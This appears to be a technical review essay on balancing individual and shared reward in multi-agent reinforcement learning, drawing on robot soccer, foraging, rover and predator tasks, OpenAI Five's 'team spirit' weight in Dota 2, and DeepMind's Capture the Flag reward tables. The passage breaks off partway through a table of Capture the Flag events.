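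They then searched for good weights automatically. After 34 training runs, the best weights on the shared reward in the predator task were 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35, so all four agents gave more weight to their preferences than to the catch. The agents needed 17.68 steps per catch on average, less than half as many as the strongest baseline. In the chord task, the best weights after 29 runs were 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49, with a score more than three times that of purely shared reward. These two results probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because the search evaluated each set of weights with a single run and the best set likely scored well partly by luck.

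The advantage surprised Durugkar and colleagues, because their theory implied only that some individual reward can be harmless. They had derived a threshold much like Apt and Schäfer's, a weight on shared reward above which the team's best outcome is stable.

A likely explanation is that the individual reward helped the agents learn. It arrived at every step, whereas the shared reward arrived once per chase, and three of the preferred strategies already worked. In that respect, the individual reward was closer to shaped reward than to gold in Dota 2. The baseline in the automatic search also had no earlier preferences, so it may have lacked the head start that the other agents got from imitating their preferred strategies before training.

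Teaching can't be the whole explanation, however. When agents preferred random moves, results were worse overall, but an intermediate mix still beat purely shared reward. Perhaps the random preference kept agents exploring for longer. Durugkar and colleagues checked whether preferences helped by narrowing the range of behaviour agents had to search, and found that this was not the reason.

Neither task let an agent gain at a teammate's expense. The experiment therefore supports using a second reward signal in tasks where the shared reward is rare, but it provides little evidence about whether a team benefits from selfish play.

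### When every fixed mix failed

A second reward signal can also steer a team toward the wrong behavior. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) uses a task in which simulated rovers explore an area with several points of interest. The team's reward is the percentage of points it has observed by the end. Each rover's individual reward is minus its distance to the nearest point, so a rover maximizes that reward by staying at one point.

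The simplest example has two rovers and two points. The first rover is nearer to point 2 but has enough fuel to reach either point, while the second can reach only point 2. The team does best if the first rover makes the longer trip to point 1. Trained on the team reward alone, the rovers learned nothing useful because the reward came too rarely. Trained on a mix of individual and team reward, they learned to navigate, but the first rover went to point 2.

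In the full task, a point counts as observed only if several rovers reach it together. Khadka and colleagues added the individual and team rewards together and tried a range of multipliers for the team reward, but the agents made no progress with any of them. In an example with four points that each required three rovers, agents trained on the mix had clearly learned to find points, but they didn't gather in groups and observed none of them.

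The individual reward helps explain this failure. A rover waiting alone at a point already has the maximum individual reward and loses some with every step toward the others. With enough weight on the team reward, joining them would increase its total reward, but the rover would first have to discover that three rovers meeting earns the team reward. With a potential-based bonus for approaching a point, waiting there would have earned nothing extra. The sweep is therefore evidence against mixing in this particular individual reward. It doesn't fully support Khadka and colleagues' broader conclusion that fixed mixes can't track which reward matters when.

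Their alternative, Multiagent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (MERL), keeps the two rewards apart. Ten teams play whole games, and teams survive and pass on altered copies based on team reward alone. A separate set of agents learns from individual reward, using the recorded experience of all the teams. At intervals, a copy of this set replaces the weakest team. The copy's descendants spread if skills such as navigation help the team, but selection removes the copy if it has only learned to collect individual reward.

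In the rover task, MERL outperformed the other methods, averaged over five runs, whether a point required one, three or seven rovers. In the example with three per point, its rovers formed two groups and observed three of the four points. MERL also did best when a team chased a faster prey. But in Keep-Away, where an opponent pushes the agents off a target, evolution alone did slightly better, and selection discarded nearly all the copies from the individual learners. The team reward in Keep-Away was the sum of the individual rewards, so a conflict between the two kinds of reward can't have been the problem.

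Selection in MERL leaves the individual rewards unchanged, unlike selection in DeepMind's soccer and Capture the Flag systems. MERL's lead over mixed reward is weaker evidence than the sweep of weights, because MERL changes the whole training method. In the rover task, it also used a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.97.

### Roles in robot soccer

The Clean Up results suggest that reward sharing affects who does which job. Tucker Balch's *Learning Roles* (1997) had studied this question directly, using simulated soccer robots that were physically identical. Teams of four learning robots played against a fixed, hand-written team of three forwards and a goalie. Moving and kicking were programmed in, and each robot learned only which of three behaviours to use (go to the ball, get behind the ball, or drop back towards its own goal) when it was behind the ball and when it was not. This gave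 each robot nine possible policies.

With individual reward, the robot nearest the ball gained 1 when its team scored and lost 1 when it conceded. With team reward, all four robots gained or lost 1. Each robot's team reward is the sum of the four individual rewards, so the two conditions correspond to τ = 0 and τ = 1, apart from a factor of four. Balch did not test intermediate values. He trained ten teams on each reward, for 100 games of ten goals.

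Teams with team reward won by an average of 6 goals to 4, and teams with individual reward lost by 4 to 6. All ten teams with individual reward ended up with four identical robots, each playing the same policy as the opponents' forwards. All ten teams with team reward developed distinct roles, with one forward, one or two goalies, and one or two "mid-backs" that always tried to get behind the ball.

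Balch's explanation is that individual reward makes defending a bad job. A goalie is often the nearest robot when the other team scores, so it collects penalties, and it is never nearest when its own team scores. The result supports him rather neatly, because the losing teams differed from their opponents in only one position. Four forwards played against three identical forwards and a goalie, and lost. (The averages include early games, so not all of the deficit comes from the final line-up.)

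Individual reward did make learning faster. After 100 games, robots with individual reward changed policy 0.05 times per game on average, compared with 0.25 for robots with team reward. With team reward, one robot would often keep switching between goalie and mid-back. The noise argument favored individual reward here and the incentive argument favored team reward, but incentives mattered more. With only nine policies to choose from, the robots could learn well enough despite a noisy reward.

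The robots developed their roles during training. They all started with the same blank table of expected rewards, but each updated its own table, so small random differences early on could grow into different roles. Copies of a single network, as in OpenAI Five, can't develop different roles in this way.

### Measuring how different teammates are

Balch needed a number for how varied a team was and borrowed one from information theory. Group the robots that behave identically, and let pᵢ be the proportion of the team in group i. The team's simple social entropy is:

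H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A team of four identical robots has an entropy H of 0, and a team of four robots that all differ has an entropy of 2, the maximum for that size. A team with three identical robots and one different robot has an entropy of 0.81. The soccer teams with team reward always had two robots in one role and one in each of two other roles, so their entropy was 1.5.

The measure works for nine policies but breaks down when there are thousands, since nearly every robot then differs from every other in some detail and H is always close to its maximum. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, therefore added a distance between two robots a and b. For each situation i, it asks whether the two would act differently and weights the answer by how often they are in that situation:

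D(a, b) = Σᵢ ½(pᵢᵃ + pᵢᵇ) dᵢ

Here pᵢᵃ is the proportion of time robot a spends in situation i, and dᵢ is 1 if the robots choose different actions there and 0 if they choose the same one. Two robots that disagree only in situations neither encounters have a distance of 0. Hierarchic social entropy groups robots at many levels of this distance, starting with exact matches, and combines the results, so two distinct roles raise the entropy more than two slight variations on one role.

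Neither measure shows whether the differences are useful, since four robots acting on four different random policies get very high values on both. To show role specialization, an experiment also has to show that the jobs complement each other, for instance by replacing the goalie with a second forward and recording the change in score.

### Why foraging came out the other way

Balch's second task, foraging, gave the opposite result to soccer. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, teams of one to eight simulated robots had ten minutes to collect red and blue objects and take them to the matching bins. Balch compared a reward for the robot that made a delivery, a reward for the whole team whenever anyone made one, and a shaped reward for steps along the way, such as picking up an object and carrying it towards a bin. Each type of reward had 12,000 trials, 300 for each team size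 in each of five arenas.

This time team reward did worst. The individual and shaped rewards did about equally well, and both matched Balch's best hand-programmed team. Shaped reward led to stable behaviour soonest but had no lasting advantage. Teams with team reward were again the most diverse at every size from two robots up. More diverse foraging teams tended to perform worse, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between diversity and performance.

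Changing the reward affected both the robots' diversity and their foraging performance, so the correlation between the two doesn't show that diversity made the robots worse at foraging. Balch's soccer robots began identical, but his foraging robots began with random policies and were therefore as diverse as possible. Rewarding each robot for its own deliveries pushed them all towards the same good policy. A noisier team reward would have pushed them less consistently, so some of the final diversity may have been left over from the start.

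Balch's tentative explanation is that one robot can forage alone whereas soccer requires a team, and that differences between agents are more likely to help in a task that requires several of them. A trial with real robots is consistent with the point about foraging. After training on individual reward, one robot collected 8.4 objects on average and two collected 14.6, so the second robot added about three-quarters as much as the first. The trial doesn't compare rewards, because Balch tested only individually rewarded policies on the real robots.

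The second half needs refining, because if a point of interest counts only when three rovers reach it together, the three depend on each other completely, yet they should all do the same thing.

### When a team gains from roles

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) gives a more precise condition. In its model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and a second turns the task scores into the team's reward. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward the team can get when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can get when they must all divide it the same way.

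Suppose two players each divide one unit of effort between attack and defence. Each job needs only one good player, so its score is the higher of the two players' efforts, and the team's score is the lower of the two job scores. If both players split their effort evenly, the team scores ½. If one attacks and the other defends, it scores 1, so the gain from having roles is ½. With M jobs and at least M players, the gain is (M − 1)/M.

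Now suppose the score for a job is the players' average effort. Two all-rounders produce ½ in each job, and so do two specialists, so the gain is zero. The gain is also zero if the score is the least effort any player puts into the job, as with the three rovers. The same is true if the team's reward depends only on its best job, because everybody can then do that job.

The general result concerns what happens when the same total effort on a task comes from fewer agents. If concentrating effort raises the task's score, roles increase the team's reward, except where the best uniform plan is for everyone to work full time on a single task. If spreading effort evenly is at least as good, roles bring no gain. (In mathematical terms, the first kind of scoring function is strictly Schur-convex and the second is Schur-concave.)

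The model accounts for both of Balch's results. In foraging, deliveries add up, so specialists have no advantage over all-rounders and team reward adds noise without any benefit. In soccer, one robot that stays back can protect the goal for the whole team. Clean Up resembles soccer in this respect, because apples won't grow without cleaning but two cleaners are enough for six agents.

Amir and colleagues tested the predictions with trained agents in games of tag, football and navigation to several goals, and report that the predictions held. They also found that the measured gain disappeared when agents could observe more of their surroundings. Agents with the same network could then take different roles because they saw different things, so they no longer needed separate networks. This is relevant to large systems that share one network among teammates.

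The theorems describe the best possible teams but don't show whether training finds them. They also assume that all agents work for the same team reward, so they don't determine a mixing weight. Together with the earlier experiments, they suggest first checking whether a team benefits when its agents take different roles. If it doesn't, as in foraging, agents trained on individual reward learn faster and do almost as well. If it does, agents must share enough reward to make it worthwhile to do jobs that earn no individual reward, but in Clean Up, complete sharing put too many agents into those jobs.

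Agents on a team don't all need the same weights. The best weights in the chord task ranged from 0.49 to 0.98. In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) train agents that each learn their own priorities among several team objectives. They prove that, under suitable conditions, giving agents different priorities improves the team's result, and they report better performance in several test environments and a traffic-control task. Their weights apply to different objectives rather than to individual and team reward, but unequal weights would be one way to decide which of several identical agents does which job.

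### From short tasks to long games

A chase in the predator task lasts at most 100 steps, an episode of Clean Up lasts 1,000, and a game of Dota 2 lasts about 20,000. Dota 2 therefore has more actions and more luck between a decision and its result, which could make individual reward more valuable than in the small tasks. It could also make individual reward more misleading, because an agent has longer to collect gold before the team's result corrects it. We can't tell from the small experiments which effect is larger.

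These experiments also leave out the kind of selfish play that matters most in Dota 2, which is taking a resource that a teammate could put to better use. An apple in Clean Up is worth 1 to whoever picks it and has no further use, whereas the value of gold to a Dota 2 team depends on which hero gets it. The selfish play in these experiments was free riding on others' unrewarded work or crowding around the ball.

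Most of these experiments had no opponent that improved during training. Balch's robots always faced the same hand-coded team, and Clean Up had no opposing team. In self-play, the usefulness of a role changes as the opponents change. A goalie is of little use against a team that can't yet shoot, so a reward that produces good roles against a fixed opponent may produce them too early or too late against a learning one.

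All of these sweeps also kept the weights constant during a run. Radke and colleagues propose adjusting them as agents learn, with more individual reward where the signal is weak and more sharing where agents have become selfish, but did not test this. OpenAI did raise its mixing weight during training, and examined the question in Dota 2 itself in its experiments with team spirit.

Averaging over many more games reduces the noise from sharing reward but not the incentive to free ride. The best weight on team reward for a large training run may therefore be higher than the 0.8 that worked for six agents in Clean Up, even if the game is harder.

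## OpenAI Five: a mixing weight raised during training

OpenAI first trained its Dota 2 agents mostly on individual reward, then raised the mixing weight, which it called team spirit, as the agents improved. The main run was far larger than the small experiments. OpenAI (2019) estimated that it lasted ten months and gave the agents about 45,000 years of play. Repeating such a run for every value of one setting would cost too much, so the evidence about team spirit comes from short runs at a smaller scale, one later run with a different schedule, and descriptions of how the agents played.

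### Five copies of one network

One network of about 159 million parameters played all five heroes. Each hero had its own copy, with a separate memory of the game so far. Teammates in Dota 2 share their vision of the map, so the copies received nearly the same set of about 16,000 values at every step. The only differences were the input identifying which hero the copy controlled and a few values such as the distance from that hero to other units.

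This set-up makes coordination easier whatever the reward. OpenAI (2018) wrote in its June announcement that the copies had no explicit communication channel and that team spirit controlled their teamwork. Blogging about the announcement that month, Alex Irpan found it interesting that a single number was enough, but less so after he considered the agents' inputs. Each agent sees its teammates' positions, health and abilities, so it can usually work out what they have just done. For example, if a teammate has less mana (the resource that powers abilities) than before and one of its abilities is recharging, the teammate has just used that ability.

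The final version also had a small direct link between the copies. For a quarter of the values in its processed input, each copy received the highest value among the five copies. Berner and colleagues added this so that a copy could respond to inputs that only a teammate received, but they did not test whether those inputs mattered.

### What the agents earned reward for

OpenAI's team chose the rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and later made only minor changes. Berner and colleagues label each reward "Solo", meaning that only the hero concerned receives it, or "Team", meaning that all five receive it in full. These are some of the main ones:

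| Event | Raw reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | the hero |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | the hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero |
| Dying | −1 | the hero |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | all five |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | all five |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | all five |
| Losing the courier, which delivers items | −2 | all five |
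| Winning | 5 | all five |

OpenAI made the reward for killing an enemy hero negative to reduce the total reward for a kill, which also brings a lot of gold and experience. It gave two-thirds of the reward for destroying a building gradually, as the building lost health, and the rest when it fell.

The mixing weight changes only what a hero gets from the solo rewards, so raising it makes a hero's own gold less valuable to it relative to towers and wins:

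| Mixing weight τ | Hero's reward for earning 100 gold | Hero's penalty for dying | Own gold worth as much as an outermost tower | Own gold worth as much as a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 375 | 833 |
| 0.3 | 0.456 | 0.76 | 493 | 1,096 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 625 | 1,389 |
| 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.36 | 1,042 | 2,315 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 1,875 | 4,167 |

At every τ, a tower adds as much to the team's total reward as 1,875 gold, because all five heroes receive the reward for it. A single hero's reward has the same tradeoff between gold and towers only at τ = 1.

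Even at τ = 0, the reward was not purely individual. A hero that gave up 300 gold to help destroy a tower gained more reward than it lost, provided the tower would not have fallen without its help. Berner and colleagues describe τ = 0 as "every hero for themselves", which is true only of the solo rewards.

Raising τ gives each hero a share of the reward for its teammates' gold, but the table shows that it also makes the hero's personal statistics count for less relative to buildings and wins. If agents play better at a higher τ, either change could be the reason. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by cutting the solo rewards to a fifth without sharing them, which would give a hero's own gold the same value relative to towers as at τ = 1. Berner and colleagues report no such run.

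### Subtracting the enemy's reward

OpenAI made two more adjustments. It subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, which gives:

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄ − ρ̄_enemy

According to OpenAI's announcement, this stops agents from finding situations in which both sides gain. Otherwise, for example, two teams could both earn reward by collecting gold peacefully, without trying to win.

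The subtracted term is the same for all five heroes, so it works as a team reward at any τ. When an enemy hero dies, the enemy team's average reward falls by 0.2, so every hero on the other team gains 0.2, wherever it is on the map. Keeping an enemy from collecting 100 gold is worth 0.12 to each hero. Even at τ = 0, agents had a shared interest in hurting the other team, though each still gained more by collecting gold itself than by leaving it to a teammate.

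The other adjustment reduces most rewards as a game goes on. Heroes grow so powerful that they earn much more gold and experience at the end than at the beginning, and training would otherwise concentrate on the late game. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Destroying a tower after ten minutes earns a reward of 1.35 instead of 2.25. After 45 minutes, the rewards for gold and towers are about a tenth of their original value, while a win still earns 5. At τ = 0, a win is worth as much to a hero as 833 gold in the first minute, but about 8,300 gold in the forty-fifth. The shared result therefore becomes more important as each game goes on, even when τ stays the same.

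### When OpenAI raised the weight

In the main run, which began on June 30, 2018, team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1.0. Berner and colleagues do not date the increase, but they report that OpenAI added an item called Divine Rapier on November 28, after team spirit had reached 1. The agents therefore trained on full team reward for at least the last four and a half months before their April 2019 match against the world champions. OpenAI usually made changes like the one to team spirit gradually, over one to three days, and it decided when to change training settings by watching for plateaus in the agents' improvement.

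The June 2018 announcement gives a different range, from 0 to 1, but it describes the system as of June 6, before the main run began. In August, OpenAI (2018) said the model it was then using had started training on June 9, while the paper gives June 30. Both dates are after June 6. The most likely explanation for the different ranges is that OpenAI started an earlier run at 0 and the main run at 0.3.

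OpenAI's announcement and paper both describe team spirit as increasing during training. The Verge's *AI bots trained for 180 years a day to beat humans* instead described it as rising during each match, so that bots began every game pursuing individual goals. The time adjustment makes the win count for more as a match goes on, but it applies equally to an agent's own gold and to the team's towers.

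After the main run, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. During the main run, OpenAI had changed the network's design and the game rules about every two weeks and carried the trained network over each time, a process it called surgery. Rerun had the final design and rules from the start. Its team spirit stayed at 0.3 for 13 days, until the agent had a TrueSkill rating of about 210, and then rose to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI had planned to raise it to 1.0 later but stopped the run first. By then, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and had used about a fifth as much computing power as the main run.

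Rerun shows that agents can reach a superhuman level at Dota 2 without full team reward. At τ = 0.8, a hero maximizing its own reward should keep a prize even if it is worth up to 2.25 times as much to a teammate. Either such prizes seldom decide games, or Rerun's other strengths made up for what the team lost this way.

Rerun's victory doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1.0. The two agents differed in their whole training history, and Berner and colleagues link the main run's lower final level to surgery. Rerun was also still improving when training ended, so raising the weight to 1.0 at the end might or might not have helped it further.

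### Which weight learned fastest

Berner and colleagues compared fixed values of team spirit in small-scale runs, which generally used an eighth of Rerun's batch size (the amount of play that goes into each update of the network) and covered about the first week of training. For each run, they measured how many updates the agent needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating and compared that with a baseline run with team spirit at 0.3. On this scale, an agent that plays at random scores 0, a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. A difference of 8.3 points means the stronger agent wins about 80% of games.

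At ratings below 125, the run with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest. The runs at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the run at 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest. Berner and colleagues hypothesized that 1.0 would be best later in training, because it rewards what OpenAI ultimately wanted. The experiment ended nearly 80 points below the rating of the agent that beat the champions, a gap of more than nine steps, where each step is an agent that beats the previous one in 80% of games.

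The order fits the prediction that a high weight does the most harm early in training, but the ablation measured skill, not the noise in the learning signal. If teammates' luck is independent, the noise formula predicts that a team of five needs only 2% more samples at τ = 0.3 than at τ = 0, and 11% more at τ = 0.5. Differences that small would be hard to see, since four baseline runs with identical settings varied by about 2 TrueSkill points. If the early advantage of τ = 0 is real, correlated luck among teammates may have made sharing noisier than the formula predicts. The greater weight on towers may also have slowed agents that could not yet destroy one.

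The results also suggest that Rerun could have raised the weight earlier. The weight stayed at 0.3 until Rerun reached a rating of 210, but 0.5 already worked better in the small runs at 150. Rerun's batches were also eight times as large, which reduces the noise from sharing and so further supports an earlier increase. Berner and colleagues concede that the schedule is "far from optimized".

### Learning from the result alone

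Another small run removed all shaped reward, leaving only the result of the game. Every agent on a team then receives the same reward at every τ, so this was pure team reward in its sparsest form. OpenAI used an hour-long horizon for this run, so at the start of a 20,000-step game the result was discounted to about 45% of its full value.

The agents reached a TrueSkill of 155 and consistently beat the hand-written program, though they needed far more games than agents with shaped reward. After watching their games, Berner and colleagues thought the agents played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. Some coordination can therefore appear without individual reward. The weak opening is consistent with the difficulty of assigning credit over time.

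OpenAI's announcement reports that in an earlier experiment with the one-against-one version of Dota 2, an agent rewarded only for the result learned about ten times more slowly than usual and partly stalled at a lower level. The agent had no teammates, so confusion about who had earned the reward can't have been the cause. Much of the slowdown in the five-player run probably also comes from the delay before the reward. The five-player run seems to have come later. In April 2019, an OpenAI team member with the username nadipity, answering questions on Reddit, wrote that the team had tried this reward with one player a side but not yet with five.

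### Random team spirit and a set of zeros

OpenAI also tried randomizing team spirit. At the start of each game, it drew one of four values and told the agents which one, hoping they would explore both very selfless and very selfish styles of play. OpenAI soon decided this wasn't helping and went back to a single value. Berner and colleagues give no measurements, so the attempt is weak evidence about whether the method could work with more training.

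The network represented each of the four values by 128 learned numbers. OpenAI had no easy way to remove them, so it left one set permanently in place. Much later, while investigating a failed surgery, a team member replaced those 128 numbers with zeros, and the changed agent won about 55% of its games against the unchanged one. Random changes in other directions always made the agent worse, and Berner and colleagues do not know why changing the numbers to zero helped.

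They explain that training had missed the improvement because the agent's shaped reward stayed about the same even though it won more games. Training optimizes the reward, so almost nothing pushed the agent towards the better version. Changing the weight on team reward doesn't help, because sharing the reward among the five heroes adds no information about the improvement.

### The Divine Rapier problem

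Divine Rapier is a very valuable weapon that drops when its owner dies, and anyone, including an enemy, can pick it up. When OpenAI first tried to reproduce its result with all the final items available from the start, the agents learned to use Rapier, and then their reward and TrueSkill both fell. When OpenAI repeated the run without Rapier, the agents kept improving.

The main run had no such trouble, and Berner and colleagues suggest this was because its agents encountered Rapier only after team spirit had reached 1. A weapon that changes hands can make rewards swing widely, and the network then has more difficulty learning to predict future reward. It uses these predictions to judge its own actions. At τ = 1, a hero's reward is the same whichever teammate profits from the weapon, and averaging over five heroes smooths out some of the swings.

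This would be a case in which sharing reward makes learning easier. The explanation is plausible but untested. The agents in the main run had also trained for five months before they first saw a Rapier, and that experience alone may have protected them. A run that introduced Rapier late but kept team spirit low would distinguish the two explanations.

### Five heroes in one lane

Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases, and computer-controlled creatures worth gold walk down all of them. At one stage, OpenAI's five agents preferred to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came. This brought more reward in the short term, but they missed the gold and experience available in the other two lanes.

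Selfishness is a poor explanation for the heroes' grouping, although the behaviour resembles small children crowding around a football. A hero that left the group would have had a whole lane's gold to itself, so individual reward also favoured spreading out. The agents had settled on something that worked reasonably well, and any agent that left the group probably died before it learned to survive alone.

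OpenAI responded by randomly assigning each hero to one or more lanes in training games and penalizing it for leaving them before a randomly chosen time. The penalty was 0.15 per second, equal to the hero's reward for earning 25 gold. At τ = 0, a hero that spent half a minute in the wrong lane lost almost as much reward as it would gain by winning. But Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without lane assignments, found little difference, and concluded that the assignments may have been unnecessary. Something else in the training may by then have been enough to break the agents' habit.

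The team saw a problem, introduced a remedy and got better agents, and only the ablation showed that the remedy had contributed little. This is a reason for caution about the other design choices in OpenAI Five, including team spirit, which has had a similar test only for the early part of training.

### Where the reports of kill stealing come from

The claim that OpenAI's agents first played selfishly goes back to a Quartz article published on the day of the announcement. *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (Gershgorn, 2018) reports that the bots were initially meant to do as well as they could individually and learned to "steal kills from each other". Raising team spirit then led them to work together. The phrase about kills is the reporter's. The article quotes Brooke Chan, an OpenAI engineer, about the later stage, when she said the agents cared more about team fights and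 saving one another. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its paper mentions kill stealing, and nobody has published a count of stolen kills.

The reward table does make the story plausible. Suppose that a kill brings 300 gold and 100 experience, and that all of it goes to the hero that strikes the final blow. Including the −0.6 for the kill itself, the raw reward is 1.4. Now suppose that a teammate is about to make the kill anyway:

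| Mixing weight τ | Hero's reward if the teammate makes the kill | Hero's reward if it steals the kill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

At low weights, a hero gains a lot by striking first, and this incentive is still strong at τ = 0.3, where the main run started. At τ = 1, striking first gains the hero nothing unless it can make better use of the gold than a teammate could, in which case taking the kill is good for the team as well.

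Lack of skill may also explain what observers saw. Beginners all attack the same weakened enemy, and any of them may land the final blow. Agents that had trained for longer would do this less often at any weight, and team spirit rose during training, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two causes. A better test would compare agents of equal TrueSkill trained at different fixed weights, counting the kills in which one hero did most of the damage but another, who could make less use of the gold, landed the final blow. OpenAI's short runs could have provided such agents, but Berner and colleagues report only the agents' ratings and speed of learning.

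In other descriptions of early play, the agents acted together. Early in the main run, when team spirit was presumably still low, they favoured large group fights over collecting resources. They often won in under 20 minutes if the fights went well, but could not recover if they fell behind. Selfish agents could still favour such fights, since everyone who joins in has a chance at kills. All five heroes also received reward from the start for destroying towers and for enemy deaths.

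In OpenAI's June 2018 announcement, the professional commentator Blitz compared the agents to "five selfless players". The agents repeatedly gave up their own safest lane to control the enemy's safest lane, a strategy that professionals had adopted only in the previous few years. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told The Verge that the bots were willing to sacrifice a lane or abandon a hero for the greater good. These impressions come from people who knew the game or the system well, but they concern agents trained with a rising weight, and no one described a comparable team trained at a low weight throughout.

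### Who got the gold

As the main run went on, the agents began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. The theory predicts this when the mixing weight is high, since a hero should then leave gold to a teammate who can use it better.

By contrast, OpenAI noted that the June 2018 agents gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, who usually get them last in human teams. That made the team strong early and helped it win fast. The later change can't be attributed to team spirit, because the weight also rose to 1 when the June agents were trained. Those agents came from a different training run and used only five heroes. In the following months OpenAI changed the rules, the network and the choice of heroes, and any of these could alter which hero should get the gold.

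Strong heroes can also end up with more gold without weaker heroes leaving it to them, because a hero that kills creatures quickly collects more even when all five compete for it. Showing that weaker heroes left gold to stronger ones would require cases in which they could have taken it safely and did not. Berner and colleagues base their description on comments by human players, and they warn that the agents' style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it.

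Scripted purchases reinforced the division between rich and poor heroes. OpenAI trained an extra output of the network to predict how each hero would rank within its team by total resources at the end of the game. Following human practice, a script made the heroes with the lowest predicted ranks buy items for the whole team, such as wards, which reveal parts of the map. These heroes therefore had to spend some of their gold on others, which made the prediction more likely to come true.

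The choice of other equipment was also mostly scripted. In matches, each hero bought items and improved its abilities in fixed orders, which OpenAI varied at random during training. According to nadipity, the team compared win rates under different scripts to find which purchases suited the agents. These scripts determine much of what a hero can do for its team, so a hero that always buys healing equipment will tend to look like a healer whatever reward it gets.

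OpenAI Five is weak evidence that shared reward creates roles, because the heroes' built-in abilities could also create them. The network did learn to play 17 heroes in different ways, in teams that OpenAI drew at random for each training game. A more informative experiment would give all five players the same hero and items and vary τ.

OpenAI Five also moved its heroes back and forth between areas of the map much more often than human players, who usually assign each hero to an area and change this only occasionally. Its heroes therefore had weaker roles than those of a human team if a role means a regular place on the map, but they could keep a job, such as dealing damage or disabling enemies, wherever they went.

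### Attacking together

The evidence for coordination is better than the evidence for roles. OpenAI trained extra outputs of the network to predict whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. These outputs used what the network had already computed and did not influence how it played. Berner and colleagues examined them in a game against the world champions. For several buildings, all five copies of the network predicted that their heroes would join the attack, and the heroes did. For a few others, one or two copies predicted that their heroes would stay out, and the replay showed those heroes busy elsewhere on the map.

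The predictions also changed with events. At one point, the predictions that two heroes would help destroy a tower rose as they attacked it, then fell back to zero when enemy heroes chased them off. An OpenAI team member said in the Reddit discussion that the agents committed to particular towers 60 to 90 seconds in advance. This makes it unlikely that the heroes met at the same tower by chance. It doesn't show whether shared reward was responsible, because copies of one network with nearly identical inputs would tend to choose the same tower anyway.

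OpenAI Five was best known for advancing as a group of five, which the rules of its matches may help explain, along with its reward. Until August 2018, OpenAI's matches gave every hero its own invulnerable courier instead of the usual single vulnerable courier per team. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the agents' high-pressure style to the extra couriers, which supplied a steady stream of healing items that let them keep attacking instead of retreating.

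The agents still relied heavily on group fights after OpenAI removed the extra couriers, though they had also learned to avoid fights and gather resources when behind. When asked about the five-hero advance on Reddit, members of the team said they had not programmed any such strategy and that the agents had found it in self-play. One of them thought the advance worked even better against people than the agents predicted, because in training they had used it only against opponents that fought together as well as they did.

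Brockman drew a more general conclusion in 2018, when he told MIT Technology Review (*A team of AI algorithms just crushed expert humans*) that coordination "can emerge very naturally out of the incentives". The agents that learned to coordinate fights with a shared win as their only incentive partly support this. But they too were copies of one network that saw almost everything their teammates saw. Berner and colleagues report no run in which teammates had separate networks or saw only their own surroundings, so we can't tell from OpenAI Five how much coordination the same rewards would produce among agents that know less about each other.

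## Capture the Flag: evolved rewards and selection by individual rating

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents had much less information about each other than the heroes of OpenAI Five did. Each agent had its own network, saw only its own first-person view and could not communicate with its teammate outside the game. DeepMind also used evolution to balance individual and team reward instead of setting a mixing weight.

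### Two levels of training

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once, each for about 450,000 games. For each game, the system drew one agent at random and then three others, favouring those with ratings similar to the first agent's. An agent that the first one would beat 83% of the time was about a seventh as likely to be drawn as an evenly matched one. The system then split the four at random into two teams, so an agent's teammate kept changing.

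At the lower level, each agent used reinforcement learning to maximize the expected value of:

Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)

Here ρₜ is the game event at step t, such as picking up a flag, and w is the agent's own table of rewards, one for each of 13 events. At the upper level, population-based training adjusted w to raise the probability that the agent's team would win.

Each reward or setting that an agent copied had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The agent then had to play 1,000 games before it could change again. If the 5% applied to each value separately, about half of all copies left all 13 rewards unchanged.

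Match results are much more useful for comparing agents than for training them, because selection only has to rank 30 agents, while training has to judge the 4,500 decisions each agent makes in a game. After 1,000 games, the standard error of an agent's win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a modest difference in skill.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write in *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's article about the final version of the work, that the agents learn from one signal per match, whether their team won. This describes only the upper level. The designers chose the 13 events and decided which would start as rewards and which as penalties. Because each change multiplied a weight by 0.8 or 1.2, evolution could shrink a weight but never remove it or turn a reward into a penalty. Every agent therefore always received some reward for its teammate's captures.

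### Thirteen events

The 13 events fall into three groups, depending on who acts. The numbers are the default points in Quake III Arena, which DeepMind used as fixed rewards in its comparison runs:

| Act | By the agent | By its teammate | By an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing a flag | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Picking up a flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returning a flag to its base | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tagging a player who carries a flag | 2 | not an event | 0 (if the agent is the target) |
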